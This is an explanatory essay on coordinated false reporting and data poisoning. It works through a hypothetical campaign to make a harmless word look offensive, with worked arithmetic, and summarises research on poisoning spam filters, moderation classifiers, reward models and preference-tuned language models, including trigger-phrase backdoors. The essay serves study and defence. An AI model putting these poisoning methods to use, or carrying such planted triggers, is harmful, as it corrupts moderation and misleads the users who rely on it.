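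Activists in Albania allege that there was a campaign of false reports in 2026. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from a group that tracks online censorship, describes dozens of removals and restrictions on accounts that covered protests against a luxury development on protected coastline. The group says that one person admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. Most of the reports appear to have been copyright claims, so the allegations, if true, are better evidence of a market for false reports than of an attempt to fake offense.

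### What Yahoo Answers shows about frequent flaggers

The best evidence that users report honestly comes from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013. Human inspectors checked reported posts before the site deleted them. Users could easily abuse the reporting system because the site did not limit the number of reports or penalize false ones.

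Users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, with a correlation of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Kayes and colleagues concluded that users were generally not exploiting the reporting tool. A platform that ignored its most active flaggers would therefore probably lose many good reports.

However, the correlation is not an accuracy rate, since it would be a perfect 1 even if exactly half of every user's reports were valid. The researchers also counted a report as valid if the inspectors had agreed with it, so any false report that fooled an inspector would have counted as valid.

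The study did not look for organized campaigns, and a small one would barely have affected the result. For example, 5,000 false flags from a coordinated group would have made up 0.05 percent of the 10 million. Because flaggers are generally honest, reviewers have a good reason to trust the next report, which could even help attackers.

Flags missed some abuse even without an attack. About 40 percent of the users Yahoo suspended had never received a flag. Users choose which posts to report, so a classifier trained only on reported posts will learn from whatever those users happened to notice or wanted removed.

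### Why rejected flags matter

Suppose the 200 accounts flag 5,000 harmless posts about marigolds, and careful reviewers wrongly uphold only 5 percent of the flags. That yields 250 false "offensive" labels and 4,750 correct rejections. Suppose also that the training data already contain 50 harmless posts that mention marigolds. The effect then depends on what the platform stores:

| Decisions the platform stores | Marigold posts labeled offensive | Marigold posts labeled harmless | Share labeled offensive |
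|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld flags only | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| Upheld flags and a tenth of rejections | 250 | 525 | 32% |
| All decisions | 250 | 4,800 | 5% |

In the first case, the reviewers were right 95 percent of the time, yet the word appears mostly in posts labeled offensive because the platform discarded nearly all the evidence that the word is harmless. Keeping that evidence would help more than improving the reviewers' accuracy. If the reviewers halved their error rate but the platform still kept only upheld flags, 125 posts would be falsely labeled offensive and 50 would be labeled harmless, so 71 percent of the stored posts containing the word would still be labeled offensive.

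More generally, let n be the number of harmless posts flagged, e the reviewers' error rate and h the number of harmless marigold posts already in the data. The share labeled offensive is

en / (en + h) if the platform stores only upheld flags, and

en / (n + h) if it stores every decision.

As the bloc files more flags, the first share approaches 100 percent, while the second can never exceed e. If a platform keeps rejected flags as harmless examples, the attack therefore largely defeats itself, because each flag is far more likely to add a harmless example of the word than an offensive one. Some damage can remain, because a word with a 5 percent share still looks worse than average if only 1 percent of all training examples are offensive.

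If a platform trains on removed videos, as YouTube does, it matters whether it also trains on the flagged videos that reviewers clear. Harmless examples from ordinary unflagged posts are a poor substitute, because few of those posts will mention a rare word.

A bloc could get around this defense by flagging the same posts repeatedly. If a reviewer rejects a flag, the post stays up and another account can report it again, but one wrong decision takes it down. If five reviewers judged each post in turn and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would uphold the flag would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, and the bloc would get about 1,130 of its 5,000 posts removed. The number would probably be lower because reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous posts. A platform that stored only the final outcome for each post would record a share of about 22 percent, but one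 that stored every decision would still record about 5 percent.

Planted posts are harder to deal with. Suppose the bloc writes 500 openly hostile posts that use "marigold" as an insult, flags them and leaves everyone else's posts alone. Reviewers uphold 475 of the flags. Even if the platform stores the 25 rejections, 475 of its 550 marigold examples, or 86 percent, are now offensive. Those 475 labels are correct, but the sample badly misrepresents how people use the word.

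To correct it, the platform would have to review some posts that nobody flagged. If people wrote 10,000 friendly posts about marigolds over the same period, a random sample of 1,000 posts containing the word would include only about 48 of the hostile ones. Reviewing 1,000 posts takes modest effort, but the platform first has to notice that the word needs checking.

### When software decides and hears the appeal

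Those calculations assume human reviewers whose mistakes are scattered. But in March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. People will keep a large role in account appeals, according to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

Some users say they could not reach a person. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta shut down in September. Ault appealed and learned within minutes that the case was closed and no further appeal was possible. Only chatbots responded after that, and they could not solve the problem. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human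 review appeals. Meta's Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about account bans, as Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

These cases are not evidence of mass reporting. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its own systems for restricting the No Kings protest movement, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. In the No Kings case, a Meta spokesman said an AI tool had accessed Instagram in rapid bursts that looked like bot traffic (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). Ault never learned which rule the Facebook account had supposedly broken, so the cause of that ban is unknown.

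Meta says that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It also says that older tools caused the five bans The New York Times asked about. If the 13 percent reduction in mistakes applied evenly to marigold posts, the 250 false labels would fall to about 218. Software also doesn't get tired after the thousandth complaint, and it can record rejections with almost no extra work. A modern language model would probably classify a post about a flower bed as harmless.

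But an average is a poor guide to any one word. A model that misreads "marigold" will tend to repeat the mistake in similar posts, whereas people may disagree about them. If the model wrongly upheld 40 percent of the 5,000 flags, it would produce 2,000 false labels. Storing the rejections would then limit the share of examples labeled offensive only to about 40 percent.

Appeals would correct few of those errors, even if people reviewed them. If a tenth of the 2,000 authors appealed and human reviewers reversed every decision, 1,800 false labels would remain. If the same model reviewed the appeals, it would probably reject most of them, and up to 200 false labels would appear to have passed a second check.

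The platform might then train its next classifier on these decisions, which would teach it the same mistake. The bloc would no longer need to fool a person, because each new batch of flags would send more harmless posts to a model that already misreads the word, and its decisions would add more false labels to the next round of training. People could interrupt this loop by judging a random share of the model's decisions, including posts it had cleared, without first seeing its answer.

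## How a moderation classifier learns to flag a harmless word

The effect of false labels on a classifier depends on how it uses labeled examples to score new text. This process is easiest to follow in the statistical spam filters of the early 2000s, which mostly counted words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) divided attacks on these filters into Type I, which get spam delivered, and Type II, which turn innocent words into "spammy" ones so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. Type II attacks are a form of availability attack.

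Graham-Cumming describes a type II test from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. The researchers suggested ignoring common words, or treating any word that an attacker could guess as neutral. Both remedies assume that attackers have to guess which words their victims use, but the marigold group doesn't have to guess because it chooses its own word.

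Graham-Cumming concluded that this kind of poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat. A study published two years later made it look much more practical.

### How a spam filter scores a word

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages that its users have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It gives each word a raw score:

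score = spam rate / (spam rate + legitimate rate)

The spam rate is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and the legitimate rate is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 indicates spam, a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail, and 0.5 is neutral.

Suppose the filter has 5,000 messages of each kind, and an attacker adds 100 spam messages that contain both a common word and a rare one. The common word had appeared in 10 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and the rare word in 2 legitimate messages and no spam. Their new scores are

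common word: (110 / 5,100) / (110 / 5,100 + 200 / 5,000) ≈ 0.35

rare word: (100 / 5,100) / (100 / 5,100 + 2 / 5,000) ≈ 0.98

| Word | Score before the attack | Score after 100 attack messages | Attack messages needed for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.05 | 0.35 | about 2,800 |
| Rare | 0 | 0.98 | 19 |

Rare words are therefore easier to poison than common ones. To score 0.9, a word must appear in spam at nine times the rate it appears in legitimate messages. A word that appears in more than one in nine legitimate messages can never reach that score, because it cannot appear in more than 100 percent of spam.

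"Marigold" is rare on a general platform but common on a gardening forum. A group may find it easiest to change how people talk on a small gardening forum, but the forum's many friendly posts about marigolds would make a classifier trained on them less likely to learn to flag the word. The group would find it easier to poison a classifier on a site where hardly anyone discusses flowers.

SpamBayes has some protection against scores that rest on very few messages. It adjusts the raw score P with the formula

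adjusted score = (s·x + N·P) / (s + N),

where N is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is a neutral starting value and s is the weight of that starting value. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the rare word starts at 0.17 instead of 0. After the attack it still reaches about 0.98. The formula gives more weight to the raw score as examples accumulate, and in this case the attacker supplied nearly all of them.

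One poisoned word is often not enough to block a message. SpamBayes ignores words with near-neutral scores and combines the scores of up to 150 others into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it marks messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, those scoring 0.15 or below as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

If "marigold" scores 0.98 and is the only word in a message with a clear score, the message also scores 0.98 and counts as spam. Adding one word that scores 0.05 lowers the message's score to about 0.55, and the filter labels it unsure. With ten such words, the message scores less than 0.01 and reaches the inbox. A poisoned word would therefore do the most harm in short texts, and many social media comments are short.

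### Blocking all mail or a single message

Nelson and colleagues tested their attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, of which 52,790 were spam. The legitimate mail came mostly from the energy company Enron.

The researchers designed their *dictionary attack* to make the filter useless for all mail. In SpamBayes, raising one word's score does not change any other word's score and never lowers a message's score, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including as many words as possible in the attack emails. The researchers tried a 98,568-word English dictionary and a list of the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

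With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, the Usenet version of the attack used 101 messages, a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that at that error rate most users would gain nothing from the filter.

Changes in the scores of individual words help explain why so few messages did so much damage. In the example, the common word's score rose only from 0.05 to 0.35, but that removed most of its value as evidence that a message was legitimate. Rare words in the same message became strong evidence of spam.

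The attack was larger than the figure of 1 percent suggests, because each attack message was extremely long. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1 percent it would have contained about 3.2 times as many, or roughly three-quarters of all the words in the training set. A group that wants to poison one word doesn't need that much text, which would be impossible to hide in a comment about gardening.

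The *focused attack* was meant to block one particular message. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, equal to 6 percent of its original size. They varied the attacker's chance of correctly guessing each word in the target from 10 to 90 percent.

The attack worked better the more the attacker knew. With a 30 percent chance of guessing each word, it changed the filter's label to spam or unsure for 60 percent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 percent of the time. The number of attack messages also mattered. With a 50 percent chance of guessing each word but only 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

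Partial knowledge was enough because wrong guesses weakened the attack only slightly. The scores of words in the attack messages typically rose a lot, while the scores of words the attacker had missed fell slightly. They fell because the attack increased the total number of spam messages without adding any that contained those words.

The marigold group knows the word it wants to poison but almost nothing about the rest of the posts it wants to block. In a long email, the other words would usually outweigh that word, so the focused attack's success rates do not apply directly to manufactured offense. But manufactured offense is also narrowly aimed, and its narrow aim is what got the focused attack past the researchers' defense. That defense rejected training messages that made the filter worse. It caught every dictionary message but could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

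Other filters of the time, including BogoFilter and the one in the Thunderbird email program, used the same method, but spammers do not seem to have quickly adopted such attacks. Mason (2008), who had worked on the 2004 test, wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use the test's method in the four years since. He also wondered whether limiting the number of words the filter learned from each message would help. Such a limit would weaken a dictionary attack but would hardly affect a campaign against one word.

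### Why classifiers that use context still take shortcuts

Unlike SpamBayes, which ignores word order, a neural classifier combines each word with the words around it, so in principle it can tell "I planted marigolds along the path" from "send the marigolds back where they came from". But training favors any pattern that predicts the labels. This can lead to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany a label in its training data, such as a single word, instead of the property the label stands for.

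A simple classifier shows how this happens. It adds up a weight for each word in a text and converts the total into a probability p that the text is offensive. After each training example, it changes the weight of every word in the text by an amount proportional to

label − p,

where the label is 1 for an offensive text and 0 for a harmless one.

If someone falsely labels the sentence about the path as offensive, the weights of "planted", "marigolds" and "path" all rise. Thousands of correctly labeled sentences that contain "planted" or "path" then bring the weights of those two words back down. But if few harmless sentences mention marigolds, the weight of "marigolds" stays high.

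By the same formula, a false label on a harmless sentence can change the model more than a true label on a hostile one. If the model gives a hostile post a 0.95 probability of being offensive, the difference between label and prediction is only 0.05. If it gives the garden sentence a probability of 0.02 and someone labels it offensive, the difference is 0.98, about 20 times as large. Openly hostile posts about marigolds may therefore teach a good classifier little about the word, because their other words already account for the label.

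A neural network has far more parameters than one weight per word, but it also learns from its errors. As long as the word alone predicts the labels well, the network makes few errors that would train it to use context.

### Identity terms

The best-documented example involved no attacker. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw examined a neural classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Early classifiers trained on these data had wrongly rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

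The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. In the test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, about 58 percent of the comments that mentioned "gay" were toxic, and SpamBayes' formula would have given the word a score of about 0.93. The neural network could use context, but its training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn that context mattered.

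The labels could have been correct, since many of the comments did use "gay" as an insult. A group that posts hostile messages about marigolds would be trying to create the same imbalance on purpose. The group would need fewer posts for a rarer word. "Transgender", for example, appeared in 0.02 percent of the comments, or about 26, so 100 hostile posts would have outnumbered the existing uses by nearly four to one.

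Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms to the training data. They assumed the passages were harmless, and 99.5 percent of the 1,000 they checked were. They matched the lengths of the passages to those of the comments, because toxic comments tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

The added text made false positives about 29 percent less uneven across 51 identity terms, by the researchers' measure. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help. The classifier's performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, so the repair did little harm there, but this also means that the usual test had given little sign of the problem.

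The same repair could work for "marigold". At a toxicity rate of 9.6 percent, balancing 100 hostile posts would take about 940 harmless sentences. But the researchers chose their identity terms by hand, and nobody would have thought to include the name of a flower.

### How current classifiers handle alarming words

Later systems still have this problem to some extent. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too many replies that challenged hate speech and too many slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and they missed hate speech that avoided explicit terms. Relying on individual words would explain both kinds of error.

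Classifiers that guard chatbots can make similar mistakes. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the guard model reacted to words such as "charge" and "punish" and to the phrase "burn it down" in harmless requests. It also found that some apparent false positives were debatable because the test's labels were questionable.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers meant to detect malicious requests from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

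Some developers still use explicit word scores. *EGS* (2026), a safety system for educational chatbots, ranks keywords by risk and starts with the top 5 percent. Phrases such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes" can rank high even though students have good reasons to ask about them, so experts reviewed the list and removed such phrases or reduced their weight, which left about 350 keywords. An expert reading that list would probably notice "marigold" at once, but a neural network has no comparable list to read.

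General-purpose language models vary widely as moderators. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several of them the same set of harmful and harmless texts, including some designed to provoke false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 10 percent of them but missed 19 percent of the harmful ones. Dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content of kinds they were not built to cover.

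These error rates measure how the models behaved without an attack. If a company gives a general-purpose model its written rules and never trains it on users' reports, a bloc cannot directly change the model through flags. The risk returns if the company fine-tunes the model on its own moderation decisions.

### Trigger phrases in language models

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that a small number of poisoned examples could change how a language model judged any text that contained a chosen phrase. They added the examples to the data for instruction tuning, the stage at which a developer trains a model to carry out tasks described in words.

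They trained models on ten data sets, half about sentiment and half about toxicity, with roughly 500 examples from each, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2 percent of the training data. The main trigger phrase was "James Bond". In most of the experiments, they wanted the models to judge negative or abusive texts that mentioned Bond as positive or harmless, which is the opposite of manufactured offense.

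The researchers then tested the models on 13 tasks they had not been trained on, such as detecting hate speech in comments. With 100 mislabeled examples, a model misclassified 92.8 percent of the negative texts that mentioned Bond. With 100 correctly labeled examples, it misclassified 55.6 percent, and with 400, 77.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

The researchers also tried the reverse, making "James Bond" a negative phrase, and the models then misjudged 81 percent of the test examples. This result is the most relevant to the marigold campaign because it shows that poisoning can also push a neutral phrase toward a negative judgment. In another test, the researchers even got models to treat "this talentless actor" as a positive phrase, despite its plain meaning.

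Larger models were not safer in these tests. With 100 correctly labeled examples, the smallest model, with 770 million parameters, misclassified only 24.8 percent of the texts. The researchers suggest that larger models overwrite earlier learning more quickly. The models also took longer to learn the false association than to learn their ordinary tasks. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten therefore cut the error rate from 92.8 to 21.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 4.5 percent.

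These models all had at most 11 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Researchers have since studied other places where outsiders can add material, such as public web comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Newer classifiers still have the same basic weakness. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a safety classifier retrained with 1 percent poisoned data flagged about 95 percent of harmless queries naming one chosen brand.

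### Control of the text and control of the labels

The experiments differ in what they let an attacker control, and this affects how much they can tell us about manufactured offense.

In the SpamBayes study, the attackers wrote the messages but did not control how they were labeled. They did not need to, because an unsuspecting person would probably have labeled the messages as spam, according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the same attacks. In the trigger-phrase tests with correct labels, the attacker also controlled only the text. Both attacks resemble a campaign of openly hostile posts that honest reviewers and annotators label correctly.

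In the tests that reached 92.8 percent, the attackers chose both the text and the label. A group could do the same by writing innocent sentences about marigolds and labeling them as offensive. Attacks that keep the correct labels typically need a much higher poisoning rate, according to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023).

People who feign hurt at other users' posts control only the labels, and the research on this case is less directly relevant. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) considers untrusted annotators who can change labels but not the examples, and tests attacks and a defense on a simple linear classifier. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) shows how an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in an image classifier by changing labels alone. But that attacker knows the training images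 and computes which labels to change, and a crowd pretending to be offended would be able to do neither.

The spam-filter example suggests that attackers can do a lot of damage by falsely labeling existing texts. If they relabel 100 of the common word's 200 legitimate messages as spam, its score rises from 0.05 to 0.51, compared with 0.35 when they add 100 new spam messages. Relabeling has a greater effect because it also removes evidence that the word is harmless. For the rare word, relabeling just two messages would leave no legitimate uses and raise its adjusted score to 0.83.

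Even an attack that needs only two messages may be hard to carry out, because the attackers must be able to label those particular messages. Annotators label whatever the company assigns, so a coordinated group of them might never see a sentence about marigolds. If one did, other raters might judge the same sentence and outvote the false label. A group can choose its targets by flagging messages instead, but a reviewer usually decides the final label.

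The reversed "James Bond" test is probably the closest example to feigned hurt, because it turned a neutral phrase negative, but the experimenters controlled the text as well as the labels. The history of "gay" in Jigsaw's data most closely resembles a campaign of hostile posts, though nobody planned it. Neither case involved people who staged offense and had to get their judgments past reviewers or other raters. Ratings of chatbot answers have a different effect, because they train a reward model, which influences the words a chatbot uses.

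## How poisoned ratings change what a language model says

Poisoned ratings change what a chatbot writes, rather than hiding what other people write as a poisoned classifier does. A gardener who asked what to plant beside tomatoes would get a list without marigolds and have no reason to suspect an omission. This would happen only if the bloc's votes lowered the score that a reward model gives to answers mentioning marigolds, and the chatbot then learned to avoid such answers.

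### From votes to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the chance that a person prefers an answer whose score is z higher than the other's. Suppose raters compare pairs of gardening answers that are identical except that one of them mentions marigolds. Let d be the score of the answer with the word minus the score of the answer without it. If raters choose the answer with the word W times and the other one L times, training looks for the d that makes those choices most probable. That value maximizes

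W · ln σ(d) + L · ln(1 − σ(d)),

and the maximum lies where σ(d) = W / (W + L). Solving for d gives

d = ln(W / L).

Honest raters who don't care about the word choose each answer half the time, so d starts at 0. The bloc then adds comparisons in which its members always choose the answer without marigolds:

| Honest comparisons | Hostile comparisons | Choices with and without the word | d | Predicted chance of choosing the answer with the word |
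|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 and 700 | −0.34 | 42% |
| 40 | 200 | 20 and 220 | −2.40 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 and 5,500 | −2.40 | 8% |

With h honest comparisons and b hostile ones, the general formula is

d = −ln(1 + 2b / h).

Here h counts only the comparisons in which just one answer contains the word. A data set of a million comparisons might include 1,000 of these for a fairly common word and 40 for a rare one. The bloc's 200 votes make up about 0.02 percent of the data either way, but the rare word's score falls seven times as far. To lower the common word's score by as much, each of the 200 accounts would have to vote 25 times.

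The effect also depends on how honest raters judge the word. If they found the marigold advice useful and chose it in 60 percent of 1,000 comparisons, adding 200 hostile votes against it would leave 600 choices on each side. The bloc would have canceled the word's advantage but not put it at a disadvantage.

Real pairs of answers differ in many ways. One may recommend marigolds in a short list while the other recommends basil in three paragraphs, and the reward model has to learn from many such pairs which differences explain the votes. Training can in principle single out the word the bloc targets, because the bloc always votes against it while the other differences vary from pair to pair. With only a few hundred votes, the reward model might instead learn to score flowers in general lower.

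### From scores to answers

In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to collapse into nonsense, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, point out. The quantity to maximize is

average score − β · (divergence from the original model),

where the divergence measures how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds that the chatbot mentions marigolds are therefore multiplied by e^(d/β).

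Suppose the original chatbot names marigolds in 80 percent of its answers about tomatoes, which is odds of 4 to 1. After training, the percentage would be:

| Penalty strength β | d = −0.34 | d = −2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 12% | almost 0% |

When the penalty is weak, slightly lower scores can therefore cause a large change in behavior. These percentages apply when training reaches the best possible solution, so a developer who stopped earlier would see a smaller change.

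Developers also combine several reward signals. If user ratings had a tenth of the total weight, and no other signal favored or disfavored marigolds, a d of −2.40 would shrink to −0.24. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would then name marigolds in 27 percent of its answers instead of almost none. Giving user ratings little weight reduces the damage, but does not remove it if the penalty on drift is also small.

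### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. It treats the change in an answer's probability as the answer's score. If π is the probability that the chatbot being trained gives to an answer and π₀ is the original probability, DPO minimizes the following quantity over all pairs:

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]).

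The term in square brackets grows when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If DPO fitted the marigold votes perfectly, it would produce the same percentages as the table above, because it reaches the same solution more directly.

DPO needs pairs, but most chatbot users rate a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from a lone thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With f equal to 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, it minimizes the average of

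1 − σ(f · β · [ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) − z]),

where z measures how far the chatbot has drifted overall on that prompt. A thumbs-up pushes the answer's probability up relative to this baseline, and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The vote applies to the entire answer, so a bloc member who votes down a list containing marigolds also votes down the advice about watering. The word stands out only if other answers with the same watering advice escape the bloc's votes.

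Attackers who can change existing labels have more power than those who can only add votes. If they reversed 200 of the 500 honest choices for the marigold answers, the tally would be 300 to 700 and d would be −0.85, whereas adding 200 votes gives −0.34. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that in a simplified version of DPO, each reversed label shifts the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker with an elaborate goal has to find labels whose shifts add up to the right total, which is computationally hard in general. Suppressing one word is simpler, since reversing any label on a marigold pair pushes training in roughly the same direction.

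### What prompts and votes alone can do

*LLM Hypnosis* tested the random-choice trick described earlier. The attacker gave a thumbs-up whenever the model picked a false sentence over a true one. The main tests used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker.

One false claim was about an animal the researchers had invented. Before training, the model chose the false statement about it in 5 percent of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 percent, or in 65 percent if the attacker had also included the question they wanted to influence in the rated prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

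Random guessing on two-answer questions gives 50 percent. The simpler attack brought the model's answers about whether the animal existed close to chance, and the stronger one made it choose the false claim more often than not. In a separate test, the researchers put poisoned examples of their own choosing directly into the training data and reached 97 percent. This shows how much preference training can change a model, but ordinary users can't add to the training data directly.

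The attack mostly failed to spread false facts when the model wrote its own answers. After training on 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, with up to 40 percent poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in 16 percent of its answers. The attack worked much better on computer code. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model left out a standard security check in 60 percent of the programs it wrote.

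The researchers suggest that shifting a model toward something it already does is easier than making it contradict facts it has learned. Any chatbot can already leave marigolds off a list, so the result for code may be the better guide to the effects of manufactured offense. But the attacker in that test rewarded a specific pattern, while the marigold group would penalize one without specifying a replacement.

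The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, they reported an effect of 11 percent on the two-answer questions and 5 percent on freely written answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but it looks considerably weaker than KTO's rise from 5 percent to 51 or 65 percent.

### Experiments with more control over the data

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more power. Wang and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the labels in a data set about harmless answers to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, then reverses the labels on those with the largest difference in length.

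RankPoison lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 73 percent of answers were longer than the clean model's. When the researchers instead reversed the ratings of randomly chosen pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, 57 percent of answers were longer. Random reversals also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 percent, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9 percent.

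RankPoison caused less collateral damage because it chose pairs of responses that the clean reward model scored almost equally. Attackers who target a harmless word get the same advantage, because honest raters are indifferent to the word and votes against it contradict little else in the data.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs instead of reversing old ones. They wanted a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, in a favorable or unfavorable tone. After they added poisoned pairs equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original dataset, the reward models scored the attacker's answers above the ones people had originally preferred in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, on average. In most experiments, a single round of training against those scores doubled how often the model mentioned the name in the intended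 tone.

Some of the added pairs taught the reward model to score an answer that mentioned the name in the wrong tone below a poor answer that left it out. A group that wanted to suppress the name altogether could use similar pairs to penalize every mention. However, the researchers used another language model to write the poisoned answers, and a bloc that only votes cannot write the answers it votes on.

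Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two data sets, one of which contained about 349,000 preference pairs that other researchers had built from Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes. People who vote on a forum can therefore help train a chatbot they have never used. Baumgärtner and colleagues added their poisoned pairs to the finished data set, so they did not test whether coordinated voting on Reddit could have the same effect.

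### Why a learned preference may not show up in answers

More recent results suggest that a model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still seldom act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make two models criticize AI whenever the subject came up. Using a procedure adapted from PoisonBench, an earlier benchmark for poisoned preference data, they trained the models with DPO on data in which 10 percent of the pairs favored the critical answer.

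| Model | Poisoned pairs on which the model gave the critical answer the higher probability, before and after training | Critical answers to new prompts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% and 98.7% | 1% and 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% and 99.6% | 1% and 7% |

This is probably because DPO compares two particular answers, while a chatbot can write countless others. For example, the original model might give the neutral answer in a pair a probability of one in a billion and the critical answer one in a hundred billion. Training could lower the neutral answer's probability to one in ten trillion and leave the critical answer's unchanged. The critical answer would then be 100 times as likely as the neutral one, but the model would be no more likely to write it than before. The probability taken from the neutral answer would go to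 other answers, most of them probably also neutral.

Memorization may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap, because the 98.7 and 99.6 percent figures come from pairs the models had trained on.

The marigold group only needs the chatbot to stop giving certain answers, and DPO readily lowers the probability of rejected answers. But a chatbot that has become less likely to write one list with marigolds may write another list that also includes them. The attack succeeds only if training generalizes from the rejected answers to the word they share.

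### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

In the marigold arithmetic, the result depends on the ratio of hostile to honest comparisons. If a company collects ten times as many honest comparisons involving the word and the bloc stays the same size, d shrinks from −0.34 to −0.04. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

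The same pattern appeared when researchers fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

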